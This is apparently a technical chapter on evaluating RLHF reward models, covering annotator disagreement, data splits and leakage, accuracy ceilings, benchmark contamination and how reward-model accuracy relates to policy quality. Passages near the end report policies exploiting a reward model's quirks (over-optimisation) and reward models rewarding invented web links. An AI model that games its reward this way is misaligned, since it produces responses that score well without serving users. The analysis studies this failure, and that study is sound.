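*Diverging Preferences* examined samples of disputed comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found recurring causes, often several in the same comparison. Such patterns would be unlikely if most disagreement came from slips and indifference. Length was the most common cause, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and taste in creative writing to 14% and 22%. In one dispute involving length, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the candidate responses were 356 and 53 words long.

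About a fifth of the disputes in each dataset involved an ambiguous prompt. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software), one response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who disagreed may have had the same tastes but understood the prompt differently. In MultiPref, 20% of disputes were over which of two refusals was better. Factual errors and other faults in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other.

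The team concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a reader could attribute a disagreement to length even where an annotator had clicked at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another on the causes, with a chance-corrected agreement score of just under 0.6.

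Better evidence comes from trying to predict disputes from the text alone. The team trained reward models to estimate both how good people think a response is and how much their opinions of it vary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at telling strongly disputed comparisons from agreed ones. Ordinary reward models, with a small gap between the two responses' scores taken as the sign of a dispute, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The gap was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The new models predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the ordinary ones, or nearly so.

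So whether people disagree depends partly on the text of the responses, which wouldn't be true if all the disagreement came from stray clicks. Kaufmann and colleagues' gain from using agreement as a sign of preference strength also suggests this. But both results would also follow if people had no preference between equally good responses. Neither dataset has repeat judgments that could distinguish indifference from a real difference in taste.

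Collecting such judgments need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having annotators judge 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that annotators don't have to invent a preference. To find out whether annotators read "helpful" in different ways, they propose interviewing 10 to 20 of them about how they made their judgments.

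## Dividing the data for training, validation and testing

A reward model can fit unstable labels as closely as stable ones, so its accuracy on the comparisons it trained on shows little about how well it will predict new ones. Before training, developers therefore divide the comparisons into training, validation and test sets. They fit the reward model to the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of it, for example to decide how long to train. They should use the test set only for the final score, after they have made all their choices.

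Validation and testing need separate data because picking the best of several versions favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models, each of which would predict 70% of all possible labels correctly, and scores them on 1,000 comparisons. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 72.7% on average, and new test data would bring it back to 70%. (Models tested on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller.)

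The InstructGPT team used its validation prompts for several choices of this kind. In one case, two members each spent an hour competing to write the introductory text that would best make GPT-3 follow instructions without further training. The team picked the winner using the reward model's scores on the validation prompts.

Researchers can easily turn a test set into a validation set by accident if they check its results while tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted their training settings by hand while watching results on RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which they then reported their main gain. This probably makes their scores somewhat too high. The gain over ordinary Bradley-Terry training is less suspect, because both methods used the same settings and performed reasonably across a range of other settings.

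### Which records to keep together

The simplest split assigns each comparison at random to the training, validation or test set. But many comparisons share a prompt, an annotator or even a response, so they aren't independent. The main decision is which of these to group comparisons by, with each group kept in a single set. If comparisons are grouped by prompt, for example, the test measures how well the reward model predicts choices for new prompts.

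| Unit kept whole | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Prediction of further labels on familiar prompts, often with familiar responses |
| Prompt | Prediction for new requests from the same sources |
| Conversation | Prediction for new conversations, including their later turns |
| Prompt author | Prediction for new users, who may want different things |
| Annotator | Prediction of choices by people who labeled none of the training data |
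| Response-writing model | Prediction of choices that involve an unfamiliar model's responses |
| Collection date | Prediction of later choices, when prompts, models and annotators may all have changed |

Some of these units nest, so keeping all of an author's data in one split also keeps that author's conversations whole. Annotators do not nest within authors, because one annotator usually judges prompts from many authors. If several annotators label each comparison, as in MultiPref, a split by annotator alone leaves the same pairs of responses on both sides. To test on new annotators and new prompts together, the developer has to hold out both and discard any label a training annotator gave to a test prompt or a test annotator gave to a training prompt. With a fifth of annotators and a fifth of prompts held out, and labels spread evenly, 64% of the labels are left for training, 4% are left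 for testing, and 32% are discarded.

Holding out a model also takes a lot of data out of training. Suppose six models wrote the responses, and each of the 15 possible pairings is equally common. Each model appears in five pairings, so holding one out removes a third of the training data. To test on comparisons in which both responses come from unfamiliar models, the developer could hold out two models, but that would leave six pairings for training and only one for testing.

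Splitting by comparison is appropriate when a developer wants to fill gaps in half-finished rankings, because it tests how well the reward model predicts the missing comparisons. But if every annotator and prompt in the test set also appears in the training set, the test score is no evidence of what other people prefer, let alone what they value.

### How leakage raises a score

Leakage occurs when the training and test parts share information that makes a test score too high for the claim it has to support. The problem can be large when comparisons come from rankings. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. If a developer holds out a fifth of the comparisons at random, both responses in a test comparison will almost certainly also appear in training.

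When comparisons from one ranking are split between the training and test data, the training comparisons often determine the answer to the test comparison. Suppose an annotator ranked response A above B and B above C. The comparisons of A with B and B with C are in the training data, and the comparison of A with C is in the test data. A reward model gives each response a single score, so once it has learned to score A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. It then gets the test comparison right even if it has learned nothing about what makes a response good.

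If $k$ responses rank between the two in a test comparison, the chance that at least one of them links the two in this way is

$$1-(1-0.8^2)^k = 1-0.36^k$$

because both linking comparisons have to fall in the training part, and each does so with probability 0.8. For neighbours in the ranking, $k$ is 0 and no such link exists. Averaged over all 36 comparisons, the chance is about 68%. So a reward model that merely fitted its training data would get about two thirds of the test comparisons right by this route alone, and could guess at the rest.

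Splitting comparisons at random can put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. If each prompt has two comparisons and a fifth of all comparisons are held out, about 80% of test comparisons share a prompt with a training comparison. With $m$ comparisons per prompt, the share is $1-0.2^{m-1}$, or about 99% when $m$ is four.

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, or just under two per prompt, and researchers have split it in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues removed long texts, shuffled the remaining 9,846 comparisons and held out 2,000, with no mention of keeping comparisons on the same prompt together. If nearly every prompt has two comparisons, somewhat under 80% of their test comparisons shared a prompt with a training comparison. *BA-DPO* (2026) instead holds out 10% of MultiPref's prompts. This precaution matters more there because the paper keeps the four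 annotators' judgments as separate records. If those records had been split at random, nearly every test judgment would have had another annotator's judgment of the same two responses in training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which also uses MultiPref, keeps all comparisons on a prompt in the same split whenever a dataset has no official validation split.

Kaufmann and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much a shared prompt matters. They trained reward models on between 10% and 100% of the training part while keeping the test part fixed. As the training data grew, the chance that a test comparison shared its prompt with a training comparison rose from about 8% to about 80%. An ordinary reward model's accuracy stayed at 71% when it was trained for three passes through the data, and rose only from 71.8% to 74.2% when it was trained for two.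 Ten times as much data should have helped even without leakage, so leakage probably added little, although overfitting may have hidden part of its effect. A small effect is plausible because a shared prompt reveals much less than a shared response. The test scores of a method trained on split-up rankings would deserve far more suspicion.

Test answers can also leak into the training data when a conversation's comparisons are split between the two sets. Each new turn in HH-RLHF continued from the chosen response, so the prompt of a conversation's second comparison contains the response that the crowdworker picked in the first. If the first comparison is in the test set and the second is in the training set, the training data include the answer to a test question. The two sets are then not independent, although a reward model may not benefit much, because training compares only the two final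 responses and not the text before them.

Keeping each prompt within one split also requires recognising when two prompts are the same. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) ignored capitalisation and extra spaces when it looked for repeats in HH-RLHF. It removed records whose full user text exactly matched another record's, conversations that opened with a common template, and some overlaps with other datasets. This cut the English records by 14%, from 168,805 to 145,740. Such a filter misses paraphrases, and it misses records taken from different turns of the same conversation because the later one contains an extra user message.

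### Customers and contractors in InstructGPT

OpenAI avoided most of these problems by splitting InstructGPT's prompts by sender, so that nobody with prompts in the training set had any in the validation or test sets. The paper describes both the split and the cap of 200 prompts as applying to each user in the main text, but to each organisation in an appendix. Splitting by organisation is safer, because two employees of one company might build the same product and send nearly identical prompts, which a split by user could place in different sets.

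The cap on prompts per customer stops a few busy customers from dominating the data, but the training, validation and test sets are still not equally varied. Based on the averages that Ouyang and colleagues report, about 5,000 customers sent the 26,584 customer prompts used to train the reward model, while about 500 sent the 14,399 used for validation. The final test set had 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers. Prompts from the same customer resemble each other, so a score on the validation set is less certain than a score on 14,399 unrelated prompts would be.

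Splitting by customer protects the test set but doesn't prevent repetition within the training set. When the comparisons were shuffled, a response in a ranking of nine could affect the reward model eight separate times in a single pass, which caused overfitting. The team fixed this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together, which also took less compute because the model had to read each response only once.

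Contractors judged the responses to customers' prompts, so testing a reward model on new contractors requires a separate split by contractor. Ouyang and colleagues did this with five-fold cross-validation. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the labels from four groups, then tested each model on the group left out. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors in the group left out, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training.

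The drop of 2.8 percentage points is small, so most of what the reward models learned was not specific to individual contractors. But with about 40 contractors, each group had only about eight people, and all of them had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. The result is therefore evidence of how well the reward models would predict the choices of other contractors hired in the same way, but not the choices of the customers. The unscreened contractors also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is somewhat better evidence of generality, though they came from the same vendors.

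The team also worried that its test prompts were unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written them for InstructGPT models. It ran a second test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed, except that the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The second test checked whether the results generalised to prompts from a different source, which no split of the original prompts could have done.

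### The official splits of two public datasets

Bai and colleagues split most of the HH-RLHF data in three ways. The standard split put 95% in the training set and 5% in the test set. They used a 65/35 split to check whether the reward model's predicted probabilities were accurate. For this check, they grouped test comparisons by the gap between the two responses' scores and counted how often people picked the higher-scoring response in each group. This requires many test comparisons, and the 65/35 split provided about 49,000 instead of 7,000. The third split divided the data in half for an experiment on reinforcement learning.

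The descriptions of these splits give the proportions but not the unit used to divide the data. If the data was split by comparison, nearly every test comparison has others from the same conversation in training. Anyone using the dataset can check this by looking for test conversations whose opening messages also appear in the training file.

The public version keeps roughly the 95/5 proportions. *CLHA* (2024), which proposes a training method, lists the sizes of its four parts.

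| Part | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpfulness, base | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpfulness, online | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | 160,800 | 8,552 |

There is no official validation part, so anyone who needs one has to take it from the training or the test data.

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset is split by Reddit post. Within each of 18 communities, Stanford put 90% of posts in the training part, 5% in validation and 5% in test, so all the comments on a post stay together. The number of comparisons per post varies, so parts with equal numbers of posts can differ in size. AskHR, for example, has 641 validation comparisons and 395 test comparisons.

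The same comment often appears in several comparisons, and splitting by post prevents the worst leakage by keeping those comparisons together. A milder form remains, because similar questions can still fall on both sides of the split. Stanford started with the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each community and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, so the dataset contains clusters of similar questions.

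The test also measures prediction only in communities the model was trained on. Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. A model trained on all 18 communities correctly predicted 72–73% of test labels overall, but between 65% and 80% in individual communities. The five largest communities supply 58% of the test comparisons, so the overall figure depends heavily on them. A developer whose product will answer questions on other subjects could get a more realistic estimate by holding out whole communities from training.

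### Why scores on the same dataset differ

Many papers report accuracy "on HH-RLHF" after changing the official split. *CLHA* moves 280 randomly chosen test comparisons into a validation set. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) keeps 1,000 test comparisons for testing and uses the other 7,500 or so for validation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* drops everything over 512 tokens, and its counts suggest that it uses only the base part of the helpfulness data. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) removes comparisons judged empty, repetitive, toxic or vague.

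| Test data | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Official test part | 8,552 |
| After moving 280 to validation | 8,272 |
| After removing flawed comparisons, in three of the four parts | 4,592 |
| Harmlessness and base helpfulness, up to 512 tokens | 3,805 |
| Random sample of the official test part | About 1,000 |

A smaller random sample makes the measured accuracy less certain but doesn't make the test harder or easier on average. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about one percentage point with 8,552 comparisons and three points with 1,000, even if the comparisons are independent. Bai and colleagues compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test comparisons. The reward model was several points less accurate on those than on the full test set, and they suspected a poor sample.

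Selecting comparisons by their content can change what the test measures. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of labels in the base test data, 70% in the rejection-sampling data and 67% in the online data, where the responses were better and harder to tell apart. If these figures hold for the public helpfulness data, the same model would score 74% on the base part alone and about 71% on all three parts pooled. A reader who saw these scores in separate papers could mistake the difference for an improvement in the method.

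A length limit probably has a smaller effect. It mostly removes long conversations, and Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy was nearly constant. Dropping later turns should therefore make the test slightly easier.

The cleaning in *Elephant in the Room* changes the test set more. Removing pairs of identical responses is sensible, since no reward model can learn which one is better. But the cleaning removed 44% of the harmlessness test comparisons, mostly as toxic, compared with 4% of the base helpfulness ones. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke toxic language in the harmlessness task, so the filter removed much of what the test was meant to cover. The filter removed less than 1% of the training data as toxic, so either the training data contained few harmlessness comparisons or the filter worked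 differently on the two parts. In both cases, the cleaned test set differs from the cleaned training data in ways that a random split would not produce.

Filtering can also affect the labels. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each comparison that agreed most closely and discarded outliers. If test labels are filtered this way, they will look more consistent than the judgments of three annotators picked at random, and the score will be a weaker measure of how well the reward model predicts an ordinary annotator's judgments.

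Developers who combine datasets face the same problem on a larger scale, because the test set of one may overlap with the training set of another. Wang and colleagues took this into account when they chose their prompts. HelpSteer2-Preference had used English, non-programming conversations from a collection called ShareGPT, so they took general and scientific prompts from another collection, WildChat, and used ShareGPT only for the programming and multilingual prompts that the older dataset had left out. This avoids reusing conversations, though users in both collections may have asked the same questions.

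### Dividing prompts between the stages of training

Each stage of RLHF needs its own set of prompts. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote most of the prompts in the first stage, and customers supplied all of them in the last.

| Stage | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 12,725 | 1,653 | 11% |
| Training the reward model | 33,207 | 17,887 | 80% |
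| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 16,185 | 100% |

The contractor-written prompts contain fewer distinct instructions than examples, because the team often combined one instruction with different sample questions and answers to make several examples. A random split would put examples with the same instruction in different sets, so all examples made from one instruction should stay in the same set.

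It helps to use new prompts for reinforcement learning because the reward model has fitted the labels on its own training prompts, including any mistaken ones. Its scores on those prompts may be less reliable than its accuracy there suggests, and a policy trained on them can exploit the errors. The new prompts should still come from similar sources, because a reward model is likely to score responses more accurately on familiar kinds of prompt than on unfamiliar ones.

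Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained the policy on 137,000 prompts reused from the reward model's training comparisons and 369,000 prompts that a language model had written in imitation of good examples. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds, so reuse did not visibly slow training. However, learning speed is measured by the reward model's scores, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting the reward model's errors.

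The final test has to be stricter than either arrangement, because the finished policy may do unusually well on a prompt that appeared at any stage of training. Ouyang and colleagues therefore took their test prompts only from customers whose prompts had not been used in training.

### Scoring a policy with the other half of the data

An ordinary test set measures how well a reward model predicts choices between existing responses. Reinforcement learning then produces new responses, selected because the reward model scores them highly. Bai and colleagues tested whether those scores were still reliable by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies to score highly on one reward model and used the other only to evaluate them.

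The static data contained about 140,000 comparisons, so each reward model was trained on about 70,000. The team used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies of every size against the largest reward model in one series of experiments, and against a reward model of the same size as the policy in the other.

At first the two reward models gave similar scores. With the largest reward models, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples, and the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The policy had begun to produce responses that scored well because of quirks in one half of the data. The second reward model was trained on other comparisons, so those quirks did not raise its scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem than smaller ones.

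The method can help decide when to stop training without new human labels, but it detects only errors that the two halves do not share. The same crowdworkers labeled both halves under the same instructions, and Bai and colleagues noticed that they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Both reward models could learn to reward invented links, and a policy that filled its answers with them would then score well on both, so the scores would not diverge. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the experiment inconclusive.

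So the divergence at 150,000 samples is good evidence of over-optimisation, but the agreement before it is only weak evidence that people would have liked the responses. The 150,000 figure applies to these models and this amount of data, and a reward model trained on all the comparisons might have stayed reliable for longer. A more direct check is to have people compare versions of the policy saved during training. When Bai and colleagues did this with their later models, the crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions.

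### Choosing a split

Suppose a company that runs a study-advice chatbot has 10,000 comparisons. The prompts came from 2,000 students, and 25 annotators judged the responses. The company could choose its split as follows.

1. Write down the claim that the score has to support. "The reward model predicts which answers our annotators would choose for next term's students" requires new students. "It predicts which answers students would choose" requires labels from students, which no division of this dataset can supply.
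2. Count how many comparisons share a prompt, a conversation, a student or an annotator. If most students contributed several comparisons, a random split will leak.
3. Hold out whole units of the kind that the claim requires to be new. Here the company would hold out 200 to 400 students with everything they wrote. If next term's students will also use a newer model, the test needs comparisons of that model's responses.
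4. Count the units in the test part as well as the comparisons. Five held-out annotators are too few for a reliable estimate, so a test on new annotators should rotate through all 25, as Ouyang and colleagues did with their five groups.
5. Search for repeats across the finished split. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) shows a minimal version for mathematics problems. It removes spaces and capital letters, then deletes every training problem that exactly matches one of 902 test problems. Since this misses paraphrases, someone should also read the most similar pairs that remain.
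6. Keep the test students' prompts out of every stage of training, including the written examples and reinforcement learning.
7. Fix the test part before filtering the training data. If some test comparisons are unusable, report the score with and without them, and publish the list of test items so that others can use the same ones.

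## What accuracy on held-out comparisons shows

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random scores give 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 5. Accuracy therefore can't reveal the overconfidence that *Diverging Preferences* found on disputed comparisons.

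Developers cite accuracy in support of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reward model predicts these annotators | Their labels on prompts outside the training data, and an estimate of the best possible score |
| It predicts other people | Labels from people who supplied none of the training labels, ideally the model's users |
| Training a policy on its scores gives good behaviour | A policy trained this way, and a judgment of its responses that doesn't depend on the original annotators |

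The cross-validation of InstructGPT's reward models tested the first two claims. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new contractors with 69.6%. Whether 72.4% is good depends on the highest accuracy any model could have reached.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When annotators disagree, no reward model can match every label, because it gives a response the same score whoever is judging. Its accuracy against individual labels is highest when it always predicts the majority's choice, and that accuracy is the ceiling. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

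An agreement rate of about 73% can arise in the two ways described earlier. If every comparison splits annotators in the same proportion, with a share $p$ in the majority, then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726, \qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2}\approx 0.836$$

The perfect predictor matches a label whenever the annotator sided with the majority, so it scores about 84%.

If annotators are instead unanimous on a share $u$ of comparisons and toss a coin on the rest, then

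$$u+\frac{1-u}{2}=0.726, \qquad u\approx 0.452$$

The perfect predictor gets every unanimous comparison right and half of the coin tosses. That is the same sum, so it scores about 73%.

These two cases turn out to be the extremes. Let $d$ be the majority's share on a comparison minus one half. Averaging over all comparisons,

$$\text{ceiling}=\tfrac12+\overline{d}, \qquad \text{agreement}=\tfrac12+2\,\overline{d^2}$$

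The agreement rate determines the average of $d^2$ but not the average of $d$. For a given agreement rate, the average of $d$ is largest when $d$ is the same for every comparison, and smallest when every $d$ is either 0 or one half. The ceiling therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons, and an agreement rate of 72.6% is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%. If the two InstructGPT figures cover similar comparisons, its reward models may have predicted the labels of the contractors they trained on almost as well as possible, or they may have been 11 points below the ceiling.

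Extra labels on the test comparisons can narrow the range. Suppose three annotators judge each comparison and the majority choice becomes the test label. If every comparison divides people 84 to 16, the ceiling rises to about 93%, because two annotators can outvote one who picks the minority answer. If the disagreement comes from comparisons where annotators choose at random, the ceiling stays at 73%, because the majority of three random choices is still random.

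*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calculates accuracy ceilings for a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs. Panels of five professional designers split 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%, so a randomly picked designer sided with the panel's majority 74% of the time. A model that got every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guessed on the 3–2 pairs would score 77%. Zhu and colleagues treat any score above 78% as probably a sign of leakage.

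Both ceilings are less certain than they look. The 74% figure includes each designer's own vote in the majority they are scored against. Scored against only the other four designers, with a tie counted as half right, a designer would get only about 60%, roughly the same as the team's best model at 61%. A 3–2 split can also occur when designers in general clearly prefer one image. If 70% of all designers preferred it, panels of five would still split 3–2 about 44% of the time, and a perfect predictor would match the panel's majority on 70% of those pairs. A model could therefore legitimately score a little above 78%.

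The ceiling on accuracy also matters when researchers use a reward model to check labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a separate reward model over five open datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it agreed with the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs, and the team concluded that misordered pairs are common. But even a perfect predictor would disagree with 16–27% of labels as noisy as InstructGPT's, so the agreement rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong and how many reflect ordinary disagreement. Better evidence is that a mixture the team filtered partly with the reward model trained better policies than the best single dataset, with 30% fewer pairs.

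### Benchmarks with checked answers

Accuracy scores on reward models' own test sets are hard to compare across papers, because the test sets differ and so does the highest accuracy achievable on each. A public benchmark uses the same test for every model. Its makers can also choose pairs in which one response is clearly better, which raises the highest achievable accuracy to near 100%.

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response, such as a working program and one with a bug. By 2025 the best open reward models scored above 95%, so the benchmark no longer distinguished well between them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on newer benchmarks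 did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to a chatbot. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The last column of the table gives the scores of an experimental model from the Skywork team, which had the highest average in mid-2025.

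| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models separately judge it accurate | 87.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority of many attempts, and a person has checked it | 83.1 |
| Safety | 450 | It helps or refuses as a written rubric requires | 97.3 |
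| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly altered one | 99.2 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 83.9 |

In the ties domain, a model should rate every correct answer above every wrong one. It also scores higher if the gap between its ratings of correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If "red" and "green" were both correct but the model rated "red" far higher, training would teach the policy to answer "red" every time.

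Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because they must rank the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time will, if its errors are independent, rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

The experimental Skywork model averaged 86.5%, and the main released version averaged 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as the judge, scored 79.5%. Newer models have probably overtaken all three. Small gaps in one domain mean little, since the margin of error on the 160 precise-instruction prompts is about seven points either way. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, though not always in full. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the ties, used 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop judging instructions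 for language models, and tested on the other 1,263, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

Malik and colleagues used checkable answers instead of preference labels because they considered preferences too subjective a target. A high score on RewardBench 2 therefore shows that a reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones in the domains it tests, but is only indirect evidence that the model predicts people's choices.

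### Predicting strangers' votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests more directly whether a reward model predicts other people's preferences. It contains 16,038 comparisons from Arena, where 6,120 visitors voted between responses from 20 models. The accuracy score excludes ties. A second part of PPE tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts from existing benchmarks and 32 responses to each from a single language model. These responses resemble one another much more than responses from different models do, so they are closer to what a reward model scores during training.

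Arena votes are hard to predict. In 2024 the best dedicated reward model got 66.6% of them right, and a panel of language models acting as judges got 68.6%. The experimental Skywork model reached 79.8% in 2025. Each comparison has only one vote, so the highest possible accuracy is unknown. By the formulas above, a predictor can score 79.8% only if voters would agree with one another at least 68% of the time, which is plausible given that InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. The score depended heavily on the starting model. With the same 26 million training comparisons, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 77.3% and one of the same size built on Qwen3 scored 70.6%.

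A model trained on a very large preference dataset may still predict poorly what other people prefer on other tasks. HPSv2.1, an image scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated pictures, matched the majority choice of the designers in Zhu and colleagues' study only 54.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both the people and the material differed from those in the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the low agreement.

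### Benchmark prompts in the training data

A benchmark score is also less convincing if the reward model has already trained on the benchmark's items. This is called contamination, to distinguish it from leakage between the parts of one dataset. Researchers usually check for it by searching for shared n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The maintainers of RewardBench wrote a script that flags a training prompt if it shares an n-gram of length seven to 13 with a benchmark prompt.

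In 2024 the maintainers warned the Skywork team about some 5,000 prompts in its training data. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on these prompts and was reproducing them. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) then ran the script on their own data and two other popular collections. One of these, Preference 700K, combines eight datasets, including HH-RLHF, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset and UltraFeedback.

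| Training data | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched, of 2,985 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

When the team retrained the models on the cleaned data, the smaller model's score on RewardBench rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. If contamination had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference.

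The team suspected that many of the deleted pairs favoured a different kind of response from the one RewardBench counts as right. Another likely reason is that the script compared only prompts. A training pair with the same question as a benchmark item but different responses is little help in predicting which benchmark response should win. The gains are about half a point, within the margin of error for a test of this size. So the experiment gives no sign that contamination inflated these scores, and only weak evidence that removing it helped.

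Searches for shared n-grams can flag clean samples and miss contaminated ones. For their 2025 models, Liu and colleagues searched for shared 13-grams and found on inspection that about 23% of the flagged samples were false alarms, typically common phrases. A 13-gram search also can't flag a shorter prompt, and no n-gram search catches a paraphrase. The team later searched for matches as short as 5-grams, covered responses as well as prompts, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination.

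New prompts avoid the problem for a while, which is one reason Malik and colleagues used unpublished questions. They also wanted to keep the benchmark separate from the tests that people later run on policies. If both used the same prompts, a reward model that had seen them could do well on both, and the benchmark would seem to predict policy quality better than it does. The team used software from Tülu 3, an open post-training project, to make sure that none of its prompts overlapped with 20 such tests. Once a benchmark is public, though, its prompts can end up in anyone's training data. Frick and colleagues propose replacing PPE's comparisons with fresh Arena votes when that happens.

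### From accuracy to a better policy

To find out whether accurate reward models produce good policies, researchers have to train policies with several reward models and compare the results. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models. Each one scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and its top-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen response in a preference pair. The team trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization, then put the policies on Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

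The best policy would beat the original Llama in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies did no better than the original, including the one trained with the larger 2024 Skywork reward model, which had led RewardBench. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena results. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of those results, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted Arena results better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is inaccurate.

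With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures and highlighted the best, which favours measures that did well by chance. Some of the same researchers had built the two top-ranked reward models. Arena visitors supplied both the benchmark's labels and the votes on the policies, so some of the correlation may reflect tastes peculiar to those visitors.

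For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The strong correlation is unsurprising, because the benchmark's own task, picking the best of four responses, closely resembles picking the best of 16.

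The link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker in reinforcement learning with PPO. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave worse policies. The policy came from the Tülu 3 project, and performance fell when the reward model had started from Meta's own chat version of Llama, even though that version and the policy descend from the same base model. The team advises developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to a model related to their own policy, instead of downloading the leading reward model.

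*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such weak links. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's current average, and the effect is stronger for responses that the policy already writes often. Suppose a policy usually tells the user who panicked about a presentation "Don't worry, you'll be fine", and only rarely gives a warm reply with usable advice. If the reward model correctly scores the bland reply as fairly good, training can make it so common that the better reply almost disappears, and progress stalls for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the bland reply as bad is less accurate, but it steers the policy towards the better one. Errors on replies that the policy almost never writes have little effect, yet accuracy gives all these errors equal weight.

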